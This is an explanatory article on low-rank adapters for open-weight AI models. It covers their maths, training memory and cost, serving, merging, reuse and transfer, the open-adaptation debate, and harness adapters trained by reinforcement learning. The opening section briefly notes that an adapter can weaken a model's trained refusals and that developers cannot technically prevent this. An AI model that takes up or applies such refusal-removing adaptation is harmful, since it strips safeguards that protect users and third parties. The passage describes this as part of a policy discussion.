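# Low-rank adapters and community fine-tunes of open AI models: how they spread capabilities and who can control them

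## How a low-rank adapter changes a published model

A low-rank adapter is a small file of numbers that software adds to a large AI model's own numbers to change how the model behaves. Microsoft researchers introduced the method, called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for language models in 2021, and hobbyists applied it to image generators within two years. An adapter can make a chatbot write in the format of one company's support tickets, give an image model the style of one illustrator, or make a model less likely to refuse certain requests it was trained to refuse. Many adapters are only a few megabytes or tens of megabytes, and people share them on hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and Civitai.

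Anyone with a copy of a model can make an adapter for it, and the developer has no technical means of stopping them. Some people see this as the main public benefit of releasing models openly, while others see it as a permanent loss of control. Still others want to know how much risk a given release adds before deciding who should be responsible for it. These disagreements depend partly on what an adapter file contains, what hardware is needed to make one, and how much the work costs.

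### Weights, base models and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what it does. Most of them are arranged in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A language model turns its input text into lists of numbers, and each layer multiplies those lists by its matrices and passes the results to the next layer. The final layer produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A model with 8 billion parameters has about 8 billion weights, which take up about 16 GB at two bytes each.

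An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer also publishes the training data. The base model is the published model that other people start from. It may already have been trained to follow instructions, although some researchers use "base" only for models without that training.

Fine-tuning means training such a model further on new data. The software runs an example through the model and measures the error, called the loss. It then computes a gradient, which shows how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. It adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight.

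Full fine-tuning needs far more memory than running the same model. Most of the extra goes to the optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into updates. The most common one, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted the bytes for Adam in the usual mixed-precision set-up, where the main arithmetic uses two-byte numbers but the updates need four-byte ones:

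- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 4 bytes for the running average of the gradient
- 4 bytes for the running average of the squared gradient

Training all of a model's weights therefore takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, compared with 2 for holding the model. For GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate that training needs at least 24 GB, while the weights alone take 3 GB. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte figure. At that rate, training a model with 8 billion weights would need about 128 GB, while a top gaming card has 24 to 32 GB.

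Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results of each layer, for the gradient calculation. Rajbhandari and colleagues put these at about 60 GB for GPT-2 when it trains on 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens at once, on top of the 24 GB. Recomputing most activations when needed, instead of storing them, reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation. Training also produces another file as large as the original for every task.

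### The adapter formula

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from a guess about what fine-tuning does to a matrix. Call the original matrix W and the difference that training makes ΔW. The difference has as many entries as W, but the entries need not be independent of one another. Earlier work had found that language models could learn new tasks even when researchers confined the training to a small random subspace of the weights. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that ΔW likewise has a low "intrinsic rank". The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary, and any matrix of rank r is the product of a tall matrix with r columns and a wide one with r rows. So they fixed r in advance and trained only the two thin matrices. In the notation of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a study that the AI company published in September 2025,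 the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + γBA

Here W has d rows and k columns and is frozen, so training doesn't change it. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is much smaller than d or k. The factor γ is a fixed number. Given an input x, the layer now computes Wx + γB(Ax), which is the old output plus a correction. A reduces the k numbers of the input to r numbers, and B expands those into a correction of length d, so the correction depends on the input only through those r numbers.

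Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model starts out behaving exactly like the published one and changes gradually as it trains on the new examples. If G is the gradient for the full matrix W′, the gradient for B is γGAᵀ and the gradient for A is γBᵀG (the raised T means that rows and columns are swapped). Because A is random, B starts to change at the first step, and A starts to change once B is no longer zero. If both matrices started at zero, the model would have the same starting point, but both gradients would be zero and training would never change it.

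The factor γ equals α/r, where α is a constant that the person training the adapter chooses. Thinking Machines used 32, a common default. The product BA is a sum of r matrices, one for each column of B and matching row of A, and dividing by r turns the sum into an average. The expected size of the first update then does not depend on r, so someone can try a different rank without searching again for a good learning rate (the size of each training step).

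Only A and B need gradients and optimizer state, which accounts for nearly all of the memory saved. The frozen weights must stay in memory because the error signal passes back through them to reach the adapters in earlier layers, but they take only two bytes each. The memory saving matters most because memory determines whether the job fits on a machine at all. The saving in computation is smaller. By Thinking Machines' count, full fine-tuning of a square matrix with N rows takes N² multiplications to compute the output, N² to carry the error signal back, and N² to compute the gradient for the matrix itself. Training an adapter skips the last N² and adds 6Nr for the two thin matrices. With N = 4096 and r = 16, it takes about 67% of the multiplications that full fine-tuning does.

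After training, the maker can multiply out γBA, add it to W and store the sum. The sum has the same shape as W, so the altered model runs exactly as fast as the original. Earlier kinds of adapter slowed the model down because they inserted extra layers that had to run in sequence. Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 20% to 30% on GPT-2 when it processed one short input at a time. Anyone who has kept the low-rank adapter can recover W by subtracting γBA from the sum. The maker can publish either the small adapter file, which does nothing without the base model, or the complete altered model, which runs by itself.

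### A worked example

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a typical size in a model of about 8 billion parameters, has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for this matrix has 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers in A and the same number in B, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the number of weights in the matrix.

Suppose the model has 32 layers with four such matrices in each, or 128 in total. The whole adapter then has 128 × 131,072 = 16,777,216 numbers, which happens to be the same as in one of the original matrices. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up about 34 MB, while the model takes up about 16 GB, nearly 480 times as much.

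The adapter also reduces the memory needed for training. At 16 bytes per trained number, it needs about 270 MB for weights, gradients and optimizer state. Adding the frozen model's 16 GB brings the total to a little over 16 GB before activations, compared with 128 GB for full fine-tuning.

Real adapters can be much smaller or larger than this figure, because their makers choose both the rank and which matrices to adapt. For Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, Thinking Machines counts about 3 million numbers in a rank-1 adapter that covers every layer, and about 700 million in a rank-256 one. At two bytes per number, the files would be about 6 MB and 1.4 GB.

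### From GPT-3 to a single graphics card

The method's first large test was on GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI that was never open-weight. Hu and colleagues wanted to solve a problem for companies operating such models, which found it too expensive to store and deploy a separate full copy for every task. Their adapters cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. With rank-4 adapters on two of the matrices in each layer, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred customised versions would fit in about 354 GB, including the shared base model, instead of the 35 TB needed for full copies. Training throughput rose from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each processor, so training on the same data would take about a quarter less time.

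Hu and colleagues also found that the rank could be very low. On a task of turning English questions into database queries, adapters on those two matrices scored 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. They did not expect such low ranks to work for every task, and gave the example of a task in a different language from the one the model had trained on. Later experiments by Thinking Machines support this caution, finding that adapters match full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but learn less efficiently once the dataset exceeds their capacity.

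After 2021 the frozen base model was the largest remaining item in memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) shrank it by quantization, which means storing each weight at lower precision. QLoRA uses four bits per weight, enough to distinguish 16 values. The software splits a matrix into blocks of 64 weights, divides each block by its largest absolute value, and records the nearest of 16 fixed levels for each weight. Trained weights tend to follow a bell curve around zero, so the designers spaced the levels to match that curve, so that each level is used about equally often.

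Each block also needs its own scaling constant, which at 32 bits adds half a bit per weight. Quantizing the constants as well reduces that to 0.127 bits, which saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model. During training, the software unpacks each matrix to 16 bits when it multiplies by it. The error signal passes through the unpacked weights into an ordinary 16-bit adapter, and the four-bit weights never change. If a long example would overflow the graphics card's memory, the software temporarily moves optimizer state to the computer's main memory.

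With these steps, Dettmers and colleagues reduced the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on one professional graphics card. They trained a chatbot of that size in 24 hours, and a smaller version in under 12 hours on a consumer card. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the quantized base took up 5,048 MB and the adapter 26 MB. Because adapters took up so little memory, they could put them on every large matrix, which they found mattered more for quality than the rank did.

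The technique remains in everyday use. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) applies it to predicting what a protein does from its sequence, and cites the same reason, that the work fits on a single commodity card. LLaMA Factory, a free toolkit that trains adapters from a short command or a web page, gives these estimates of the memory required:

| Method | 7 billion weights | 14 billion | 30 billion | 70 billion |
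|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, mixed precision | 120 GB | 240 GB | 600 GB | 1,200 GB |
| Full fine-tuning, 16-bit throughout | 60 GB | 120 GB | 300 GB | 600 GB |
| Adapter over a 16-bit base | 16 GB | 32 GB | 64 GB | 160 GB |
| Adapter over a 4-bit base | 6 GB | 12 GB | 24 GB | 48 GB |

These figures are closer to minimums than to typical needs, because activations take more memory when examples are longer or more of them are processed at once. In FinLoRA's *Resource Usage and Cost Analysis*, which covers adapters for financial tasks, training on Llama-3.1-8B took about 31 GB with a 16-bit base, nearly twice what the table suggests. With a 4-bit base it took a little over 8 GB, which fits on a mid-range gaming card. LLaMA Factory links to a guide for fine-tuning trillion-parameter models on two RTX 4090 gaming cards, with the computer's main processor doing part of the work.

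### Styles and subjects in image models

Adapters first became widely popular with image generators. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that generates pictures from text, came out in August 2022. That year, researchers at Google and Boston University published DreamBooth, a way to fine-tune such a model on a few photographs so that it could depict a particular person, pet or object. DreamBooth worked well but produced a new multi-gigabyte model for each subject.

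The developer Simo Ryu then applied low-rank adapters to Stable Diffusion, and Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* credits Ryu, under the username cloneofsimo, as the first to do so. The same mathematics works because Stable Diffusion also consists largely of matrix multiplications. *Introducing LoRA*, an early 2023 announcement from the cloud model host Replicate, compared adapters with DreamBooth. DreamBooth took around twenty minutes and produced files of several gigabytes, while an adapter took as little as eight minutes and came to about 5 MB.

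Users uploaded a zip file of five to ten pictures of a face or object, or 20 to 100 for a style, and got back one small adapter file. They then used a placeholder in the written prompt to apply what the adapter had learned, for example when requesting an astronaut riding a horse in a given style. Replicate's informal impression, from its own trials in the technique's first months, was that the adapters were better than DreamBooth at styles but worse at faces, which did not yet look precisely like the person.

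### Other ways to derive a model

Adapters are one of four kinds of derivative that Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* distinguishes when a page on the platform names the model it came from. The other three are complete models:

- A full fine-tune is a copy of the base model after further training that could change every weight.
- A merge is a single model that someone has made by combining the weights of two or more models, or of a model and its adapters, by arithmetic.
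- A quantized copy holds the base model's weights at lower precision, so that it needs less memory to run.

The categories overlap in practice. Someone can train an adapter, fold it into the base model, merge the result with another fine-tune and then quantize the merged model. The final file might not contain the adapter as a separate object.

### What training an adapter costs in 2026

By 2026 a person can train an adapter without owning a graphics card. Thinking Machines sells a training service called Tinker. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at Tinker's launch that the service runs on the company's own computing clusters, allocates the hardware and recovers from errors automatically. Customers supply examples and pay by the token. Tinker trains only adapters, which customers can download and run elsewhere.

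In late 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed a training price of $0.44 per million tokens for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is about fifteen times larger but cost only $0.737, because the service sets prices by active weights and the model activates only about 5 billion of its 117 billion weights for each token. The most expensive entry was Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at $32.

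The cost of a training job is the number of tokens in the dataset, times the number of passes over it, times the price per token. In *Tinker Model Pricing*, Huynh (2026) takes 50 million training tokens as a typical small job, which is roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examples with a few passes over each. At the listed prices, that job costs $22 on Qwen3-8B, about $37 on GPT-OSS-120B and $1,600 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro.

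Renting a card directly can be cheaper still for a small model. Huynh estimates that the same Qwen3-8B job would cost less than $5 on an A100, a data-centre card, at $1.30 an hour. This is best read as a lower bound, because Huynh's employer rents out such cards and the estimate assumes efficient, working software and a card that is never idle. Huynh also reports a more realistic figure from an actual run in a published tutorial, which trained a rank-32 adapter for Qwen3-8B with four passes over 7,244 examples. It took about three hours and used about $25 of credit, including failed attempts.

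These sums exclude the work of collecting good examples and testing the result. They are for training on examples with known answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts and training rewards the better ones. This costs more because the customer also pays for the generated text, at $0.60 per million tokens on Qwen3-8B and $25 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro.

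## How adapters are combined, swapped and served from one base model

When training an adapter costs a few dollars, a company can soon have a hundred of them for the same base model. A server can hold one copy of the base model and apply a different adapter to each user's request. A user can also apply several adapters to one request, as image makers do when they want a certain character in a certain style. Someone can also merge several adapters into the weights and publish the result as a new model. This works because an adapter is only an addition to the base weights, but two adapters won't necessarily work together.

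### Serving many adapters at once

Storing many adapters takes little space. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model, each adapter took up 34 MB, so a hundred take up 3.4 GB. With one 16 GB copy of the base model, they need about 19 GB, compared with 1.6 TB for a hundred full copies of the model.

Running them efficiently is harder. A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the graphics card has to read the model's weights from memory. This takes longer than the arithmetic, so the card can often process a batch of requests in little more time than a single one. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports that increasing the batch from 1 request to 32 lengthened each step from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short texts and from 17 to 34 for longer ones.

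This saving depends on all requests using the same weights. If an operator merges each adapter into a separate copy of the model, requests for different adapters cannot share a batch. Hu and colleagues had suggested keeping one copy and swapping adapters by subtracting the old one from the weights and adding the next. That saves memory, but requests for every other adapter still have to wait.

Punica keeps the adapters separate from the base weights. The output of an adapted layer is Wx + γB(Ax), so a server can compute the shared and individual parts separately:

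1. The server gathers up to 32 requests, whichever adapters they name.
2. It multiplies all of their inputs by the shared matrix W in one operation.
3. It multiplies each input by the A matrix of that request's own adapter and then by the matching B matrix.
4. It adds each correction to that request's part of the shared result and goes on to the next layer.

Most of the arithmetic is in the shared multiplication. The adapter step needed new graphics card software that could process many small matrices at once efficiently. With it, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one A100 card generated 1,044 tokens per second, even when every request used a different adapter. The serving program vLLM generated 1,140 with no adapters. Chen and colleagues also report 12 times the throughput of existing systems, but those systems could not batch requests for different adapters, so they often processed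 them one by one.

*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to thousands of adapters. The system keeps all the adapters in main memory and copies only those that the current batch needs to the graphics card. It uses the queue to predict which ones the next batch will need, so that they arrive in time. On one A100 running a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it handled 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Throughput hardly fell because the batch size limits how many adapters are active at once, however many are stored. A host can therefore offer a rarely used adapter for little more than the cost of storing it.

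Merging an adapter into the base model's weights is still faster when there is only one adapter. Sheng and colleagues found that merging was no longer faster with more than two, because the GPU was partly idle during each switch. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes a later system, dLoRA, that merges adapters dynamically and moves requests between machines.

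vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for running open-weight models, now both support batches with mixed adapters. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, a user selects an adapter by giving its name in the field where the model's name would normally go. vLLM can also download an adapter from a chosen list of Hugging Face repositories when a request first names it, although the documentation warns that this is insecure and unsuitable for production. SGLang's *LoRA Serving* gives a default limit of 8 adapters per batch, which operators can raise if they have enough memory.

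Using many different adapters in one batch still slows a server down. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, ran a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on vLLM with batches of 256 requests. Each step took 22 milliseconds with 8 different adapters and 49 milliseconds with 128. Part of the delay arises because vLLM schedules enough blocks of work for each adapter to process the whole batch, so an adapter with only 10 requests gets 16 blocks when it needs one. Giving each adapter only as many blocks as the largest group of requests sharing an adapter needs reduced the time spent on adapters by 28%.

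Li and colleagues also tried switching adapters off partway through an answer. On medical questions, the Llama model lost only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy when the adapter was active just for the prompt and one generated token. The model keeps its intermediate results for the prompt, so the adapter still influences the answer after the switch. Accuracy fell further on mathematics and science questions, so an operator has to test each adapter before using this shortcut.

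### Stacking several adapters on one image

vLLM currently allows one adapter per prompt. Image makers often want several, for example one for a character, one for clothing and one for a drawing style. The usual method is to add the corrections together, each multiplied by a strength that the user chooses:

W′ = W + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂ + …

A strength of 1 applies an adapter as its maker trained it (with the factor γ included in the strength), and 0 switches it off. *Multi-LoRA Composition for Image Generation* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the dominant approach and notes that people usually find the strengths by trial and error. Hugging Face's *Merge LoRAs* demonstrates it with one adapter for the style of Studio Ghibli films and another for chalkboard drawings.

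Two rank-16 corrections, B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, add up to a matrix of rank 32 at most. Placing B₁ and B₂ side by side gives a matrix with 32 columns, and placing A₁ on top of A₂ gives one with 32 rows. Their product is exactly B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, so one rank-32 adapter can store the sum. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has room for 256 rank-16 corrections that share no directions, but nothing in ordinary training makes adapters use different directions, so interference may not be rare.

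A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows the problem. Take three possible corrections, where a semicolon starts a new row:

P = [1 0; 0 0]  Q = [0 0; 0 1]  R = [−1 0; 1 0]

For the input (1, 0), P adds (1, 0) to the output and Q adds nothing, so together they have the effect P's maker intended. R adds (−1, 1) for the same input, so P and R together add (0, 1), and P's effect is lost. Two adapters that had both learned the same change as P would together add (2, 0), twice the change either maker had tested.

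Adapters for similar subjects are likely to respond to the same inputs. *Contrastive Test-Time Composition of Multiple LoRA Models for Image Generation* (2024) gives the example of an adapter for a particular cat and another for a plush penguin. Merging the two with ZipLoRA, a method designed to pair one subject with one style, often produced images with two cats and no penguin.

*LILAC* (Lupaşcu, Ripa and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with adapters that were each trained to depict one person. On a scale from 0 (no shared directions) to 1, pairs of adapters overlapped by 0.106 on average, about five times as much as random ones. Face-recognition software matched the picture to the right person 94% of the time when one adapter was used alone, but only 43% of the time when three people's adapters were added together.

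A common remedy is to train adapters to be orthogonal, so that their corrections point in unrelated directions. In the same test, orthogonal adapters did slightly worse, at 36%. Changing their strengths still left the rate far below 94%. Each subject's resemblance to its reference photos also fell, from 0.81 with two people to 0.69 with four.

Lupaşcu and colleagues, most of whom work at Adobe, were promoting an alternative in which the software adds one person at a time, with only that person's adapter active. This method scored 50% in this comparison, better than adding the adapters together but far below 94%. Their main result of 86% comes from a separate test that excluded any adapter that failed on its own.

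*Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also found little benefit from orthogonality. They trained adapters for 30 subjects and combined every pair. To prevent overlap, they randomly assigned each output number in a layer to at most one of the two adapters. People preferred the plain sum to this orthogonal version in 81% of comparisons, partly because deleting so many numbers lowers image quality. In a fairer comparison, against equally heavy random deletion that allowed overlap, the orthogonal version won only 53% of the time. One likely reason is that later layers mix the two corrections, even if they were separate when the software added them.

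Other methods combine adapters without adding their weights together. An image generator starts from noise and removes it over many steps, so Zhong and colleagues tried switching to a different adapter every few steps, in rotation. They also tried running the model separately with each adapter at every step and averaging the results, which takes more computation. They tested 480 combinations of two to five adapters for characters, clothing, styles, backgrounds and objects. Human judges and OpenAI's GPT-4V rated these methods higher than plain addition, especially with more adapters.

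Training on all the subjects together also reduces interference, but *SeqLoRA* (2026) points out that this requires having all the training images at once. Someone who has downloaded adapters from several strangers usually doesn't have those images.

### Merging into a single model

Merging does the addition once and saves the result as an ordinary model. A "task vector" is the weights of a full fine-tune minus the base weights, and for an adapter it is γBA. Task arithmetic multiplies several task vectors by chosen coefficients and adds them to the base model, using the same formula as stacking. Subtracting a task vector can weaken an ability. The merged weights do not show which model contributed what.

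Several methods try to reduce interference before adding. TIES, which Hugging Face's *Model merging* describes, works in this order:

1. It sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero.
2. For each weight, it finds whether the remaining changes are mainly positive or mainly negative.
3. It averages only the changes with the winning sign.

Suppose three fine-tunes change the same weight by +0.9, +0.7 and −0.5. A plain average is about +0.37, which is smaller in size than any of the three changes. TIES discards the negative change and averages the other two to get +0.8. Another method, DARE, randomly deletes a share of the changes and scales up the rest to compensate. If it deletes 90%, it multiplies the rest by ten. DARE relies on many of the changes in a fine-tune being redundant. Zhang and colleagues saw similar redundancy in image adapters, which still produced a recognisable subject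 after 90% of their output was randomly deleted, although the pictures looked worse.

Merging adapters raises a further problem, because each correction is a product of two matrices. Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately gives

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms combine half of one adapter with half of the other, a pairing neither maker trained for. *LoRA Merging with SVD*, a 2025 conference paper, finds that these cross-terms reduce performance. Multiplying out each adapter before averaging works better but produces full-size matrices. Singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into independent directions ordered by size, can shrink the result by keeping only the largest directions. *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* describes this option in Hugging Face's adapter library. This option also works for adapters of different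 ranks.

The same technique can turn a full fine-tune back into an adapter. MergeKit, a free merging toolkit from the company Arcee, subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tune's and keeps the largest directions of the difference. *Use MergeKit to Extract LoRA Adapters from any Fine-Tuned Model* (Gauthier-Caron, 2024) tests this on OpenHermes 2.5, a fine-tune of a model from the French company Mistral. A rank-512 adapter reached 90% of the fine-tune's performance with 30% as many parameters, though the base model alone already earns much of that score. The rank-8 result is more useful for sharing, because that adapter scored 9.5% higher than the base model with only 0.46% as many parameters as the fine-tune.

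### Can people reuse the adapters already online?

Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters. If merging could combine what they have learned, each new adapter would make the collection more useful. Researchers have reported good results from merging, but they usually trained the adapters themselves, on tasks similar to the ones they used for testing.

Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) ran the test with adapters uploaded by the public in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*. After removing files with missing licences, corrupt values or shapes that did not match the base model, they had 958 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-following model. They chose 62 tasks, including science questions and language understanding, and limited themselves to 100 examples of each, with 80 for training and 20 for validation.

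Most of the merging methods they tested are "adaptive", meaning that they use these examples to choose how strongly each adapter counts. Liu and colleagues noticed that anyone with 100 examples could simply train a new adapter on them, a comparison that earlier research had often left out. Across the 62 tasks, the base model scored 0.467 on average and a newly trained adapter scored 0.657. The merges scored as follows, first with only the public adapters available and then with the new adapter included as well:

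| Merging method | Public adapters only | New adapter included |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all 958 | 0.495 | 0.496 |
| Plain average of 30 chosen at random | 0.496 | 0.536 |
| TIES, 30 adapters | 0.467 | 0.466 |
| LoraHub, 30 adapters | 0.563 | 0.663 |
| AdaMerging, 30 adapters | 0.652 | 0.669 |
| π-Tuning, 20 adapters | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| Liu and colleagues' own method, 30 adapters | 0.652 | 0.675 |

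Merging public adapters was much better than using the base model alone, but hardly better than training a new adapter. In the first column, only π-Tuning beat 0.657, and it trains a fresh adapter as part of the merge. The best result overall included the new adapter and scored 0.018 higher than that adapter alone.

Even this small gain might not come from anything the public adapters had learned. Liu and colleagues replaced the public adapters with random numbers of about the same size, kept the new adapter, and got similar scores. They suggest that the extra adapters act as regularization, keeping the model from fitting the few training examples too closely.

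Merging did work better with more relevant adapters. Liu and colleagues got consistently higher scores with the adapters they had trained for the other 61 tasks than with the public ones. The advantage shrank as they removed the most helpful adapters for each task, until the results were about as good as with random numbers. Earlier experiments looked more promising because their collections usually included an adapter closely related to the test.

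The study covers one base model and one amount of training data, and a larger collection of adapters might contain more close matches. It also did not test whether public adapters do the jobs their makers trained them for. When combined for a new purpose, 958 of these adapters helped about as much as a hundred good examples.

### Moving an adapter to another base model

An adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights. It cannot be added to a model whose matrices have different dimensions. Matching dimensions do not guarantee that it will work, because training does not put a model's internal features in any standard order. Suppose two models behave identically, but the feature for fur is in position 1 of one and position 2 of the other. An adapter that strengthens position 1 makes animals furrier in the first model and changes something unrelated in the second.

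Fine-tunes of the same base model are much closer to one another because they start from the same weights and usually change them only slightly, so their features stay in roughly the same places. This is why merging needs a shared base, and why an adapter can often work on another fine-tune of its base model. Software does not always catch a mismatch. In one of vLLM's modes for models made of many specialised sub-networks, the operator must declare how an adapter arranges its matrices. If the declaration is wrong, vLLM loads the adapter without an error and the model produces garbage.

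Developers often replace base models, so adapter makers must either retrain their adapters or abandon them. Retraining requires the original examples, which may be private or lost. In 2025, researchers at Qualcomm proposed LoRA-X, a way to transfer adapters to a new model without those examples. It restricts an adapter to directions already prominent in the source model's weights. To transfer the adapter, the software finds the corresponding directions in the target model and applies the adapter only in layers where the two models are similar enough. The researchers demonstrated it on image generators from the Stable Diffusion family.

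Cross-LoRA, also from 2025, tried to align the directions of language models from different families. It improved on the unadapted target model by at most about 5% on the reasoning tests where it helped. Such methods could save some work when a new version of a model comes out, but they do not make adapters interchangeable. Someone who still has the training examples can retrain the adapter for a few dollars, which is probably the safer choice for a small model.

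### Generating an adapter from a description

Another approach skips training for each new task. Text-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI published in 2025, is a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. A user describes a task in a sentence or two, and the hypernetwork produces the adapter's A and B matrices in a single pass.

Sakana's researchers trained the hypernetwork in two ways. In the first, it learned to reproduce existing adapters from descriptions of their tasks. With nine adapters, the copies scored about as well as the originals. In the second, it learned from examples of hundreds of tasks, and the training rewarded it for generating adapters that made the base model answer correctly. This version could also produce useful adapters for tasks outside its training data, although adapters trained on a task's own examples were generally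 better.

In 2026 Sakana followed it with Doc-to-LoRA, which generates an adapter from a document instead of a task description. The adapter lets the model answer questions about the document without the text in its prompt.

Both methods shift the work of training from the person who wants an adapter to the developer of the hypernetwork, who has to train it in advance for a particular base model. Users then need no examples or knowledge of training. The quality of the result depends on how closely the request resembles what the hypernetwork has learned.

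## The case that open adaptation benefits developers and users

Cheap adapters let people who need a specialised model make it themselves. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, is one of the main advocates of this approach. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) opens with a letter from Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian. He describes a broadcaster in New Zealand, farmers in East Africa and a public consortium in Switzerland that all use models from outside the large AI companies, and writes that "the whole idea" is that they own what they use.

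Hugging Face shares much of this view. So do the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, and Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training a capable model from scratch is very expensive, but someone has to pay for it only once.
2. Adapting the finished model is cheap.
3. People with local knowledge or private data can therefore meet needs that the original developer would not.
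4. They don't need the developer's permission, and the developer cannot cut them off later.

### Sharing the cost of pretraining

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large amount of text. Suppose pretraining costs P, adapting the resulting model costs a, and n organisations each want a specialised model. If they all start from scratch, they pay n(P + a) in total. If one of them publishes its pretrained weights and the others adapt those, they pay P + na, which saves (n − 1)P. Most small organisations could never have paid P, so without published weights they would have to rent a model or do without one.

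Companies also build products this way. Cognition, which sells coding agents, trained its SWE-2 model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the added training raised the model's score on the company's own coding benchmark from 44.2% to 50.0%.

Adaptation isn't always cheap. The software company RadixArk retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, on about 1,200 long tasks. According to the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR's *RadixArk, 과제 1,200개 강화학습만으로 Qwen3.8-27B를 다듬은 DaisyRose-27B 공개 (feat. Miles)* (2026), this took 144 H200 data-centre cards 18 days, or about 62,000 card-hours. At Hugging Face's price of $5 per card-hour, that would cost about $310,000, compared with about $22 for the small jobs in the first section.

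Someone still has to pay for pretraining. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites Mozilla's finding that open models account for 20% of AI usage, measured in tokens, but only 4% of revenue. Private developers need some other return, but public money can also fund pretraining. The Swiss consortium in Krikorian's letter trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

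### Hugging Face's harness adapters

An agent harness is the program through which a language model uses tools. It gives the model its instructions, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. Harnesses differ in their prompts and tools, so the same model can do well in one and badly in another. Burtenshaw and Younes B (2026) explain in *Harness Adapters for All, Now!* that a model with little practice in a harness can spend longer working out how to use the harness's tools by trial and error.

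In November 2026 Hugging Face published *Introducing harness adapters* (2026), in which its researchers adapted Qwen3.8-27B to three harnesses, named pi, OpenCode and Hermes Agent. They trained one adapter for each by reinforcement learning. PyTorchKR's *Inkling 2 Mini 하네스 어댑터 6종 공개* (2026) describes the training loop:

1. The ordinary, unmodified harness runs a task in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and calls the model as usual.
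2. A program between the harness and the model records every token that the model generates.
3. A checker grades the result, for example by running tests on code that the model was supposed to fix.
4. The trainer compares several attempts at the same task and adjusts the adapter to make the better ones more likely.

A successful attempt earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0. If every attempt at a task fails, the rewards are identical and the adapter learns nothing, so the researchers need tasks that the model can solve some of the time. Successful attempts also earn a small bonus for making few tool calls. In a December follow-up, the bonus for n calls was 0.1 × (1 − n/30), with a minimum of zero, so an attempt that succeeded after 6 calls earned 1.08 and one that needed 30 or more earned 1.

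The adapter for pi raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents, from 39% to 55% and cut average usage from 2,900 tokens per task to 1,500. らぼまる's *Hugging Face、Qwen3.8-27Bハーネス別LoRAアダプター公開* (2026), a Japanese news report, quotes these figures.

Local Model Watch's *「Qwen3.8-27B-pi-adapted」コード・端末操作特化LoRAアダプター* (2026) gives more detail from Hugging Face's own description of the adapter, which has rank 32 and covers seven kinds of matrix in each layer. In one attempt at each of 86 tasks, the adapted model solved 16 that the base model failed, while the base model solved 2 that the adapted model failed. A difference that large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0013). The researchers had used some of these tasks to choose which version of the adapter to publish, but the gain was just as large on the 68 they had not used.

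On 51 hard software repairs from SWE-bench Pro, the adapter also raised the score from 39.2% to 64.7%. In one repair, the base model repeated searches and reran snippets of code until it reached the 100-step limit. The adapted model found the faulty function, edited it, ran the tests and fixed the last failing case in eight tool calls.

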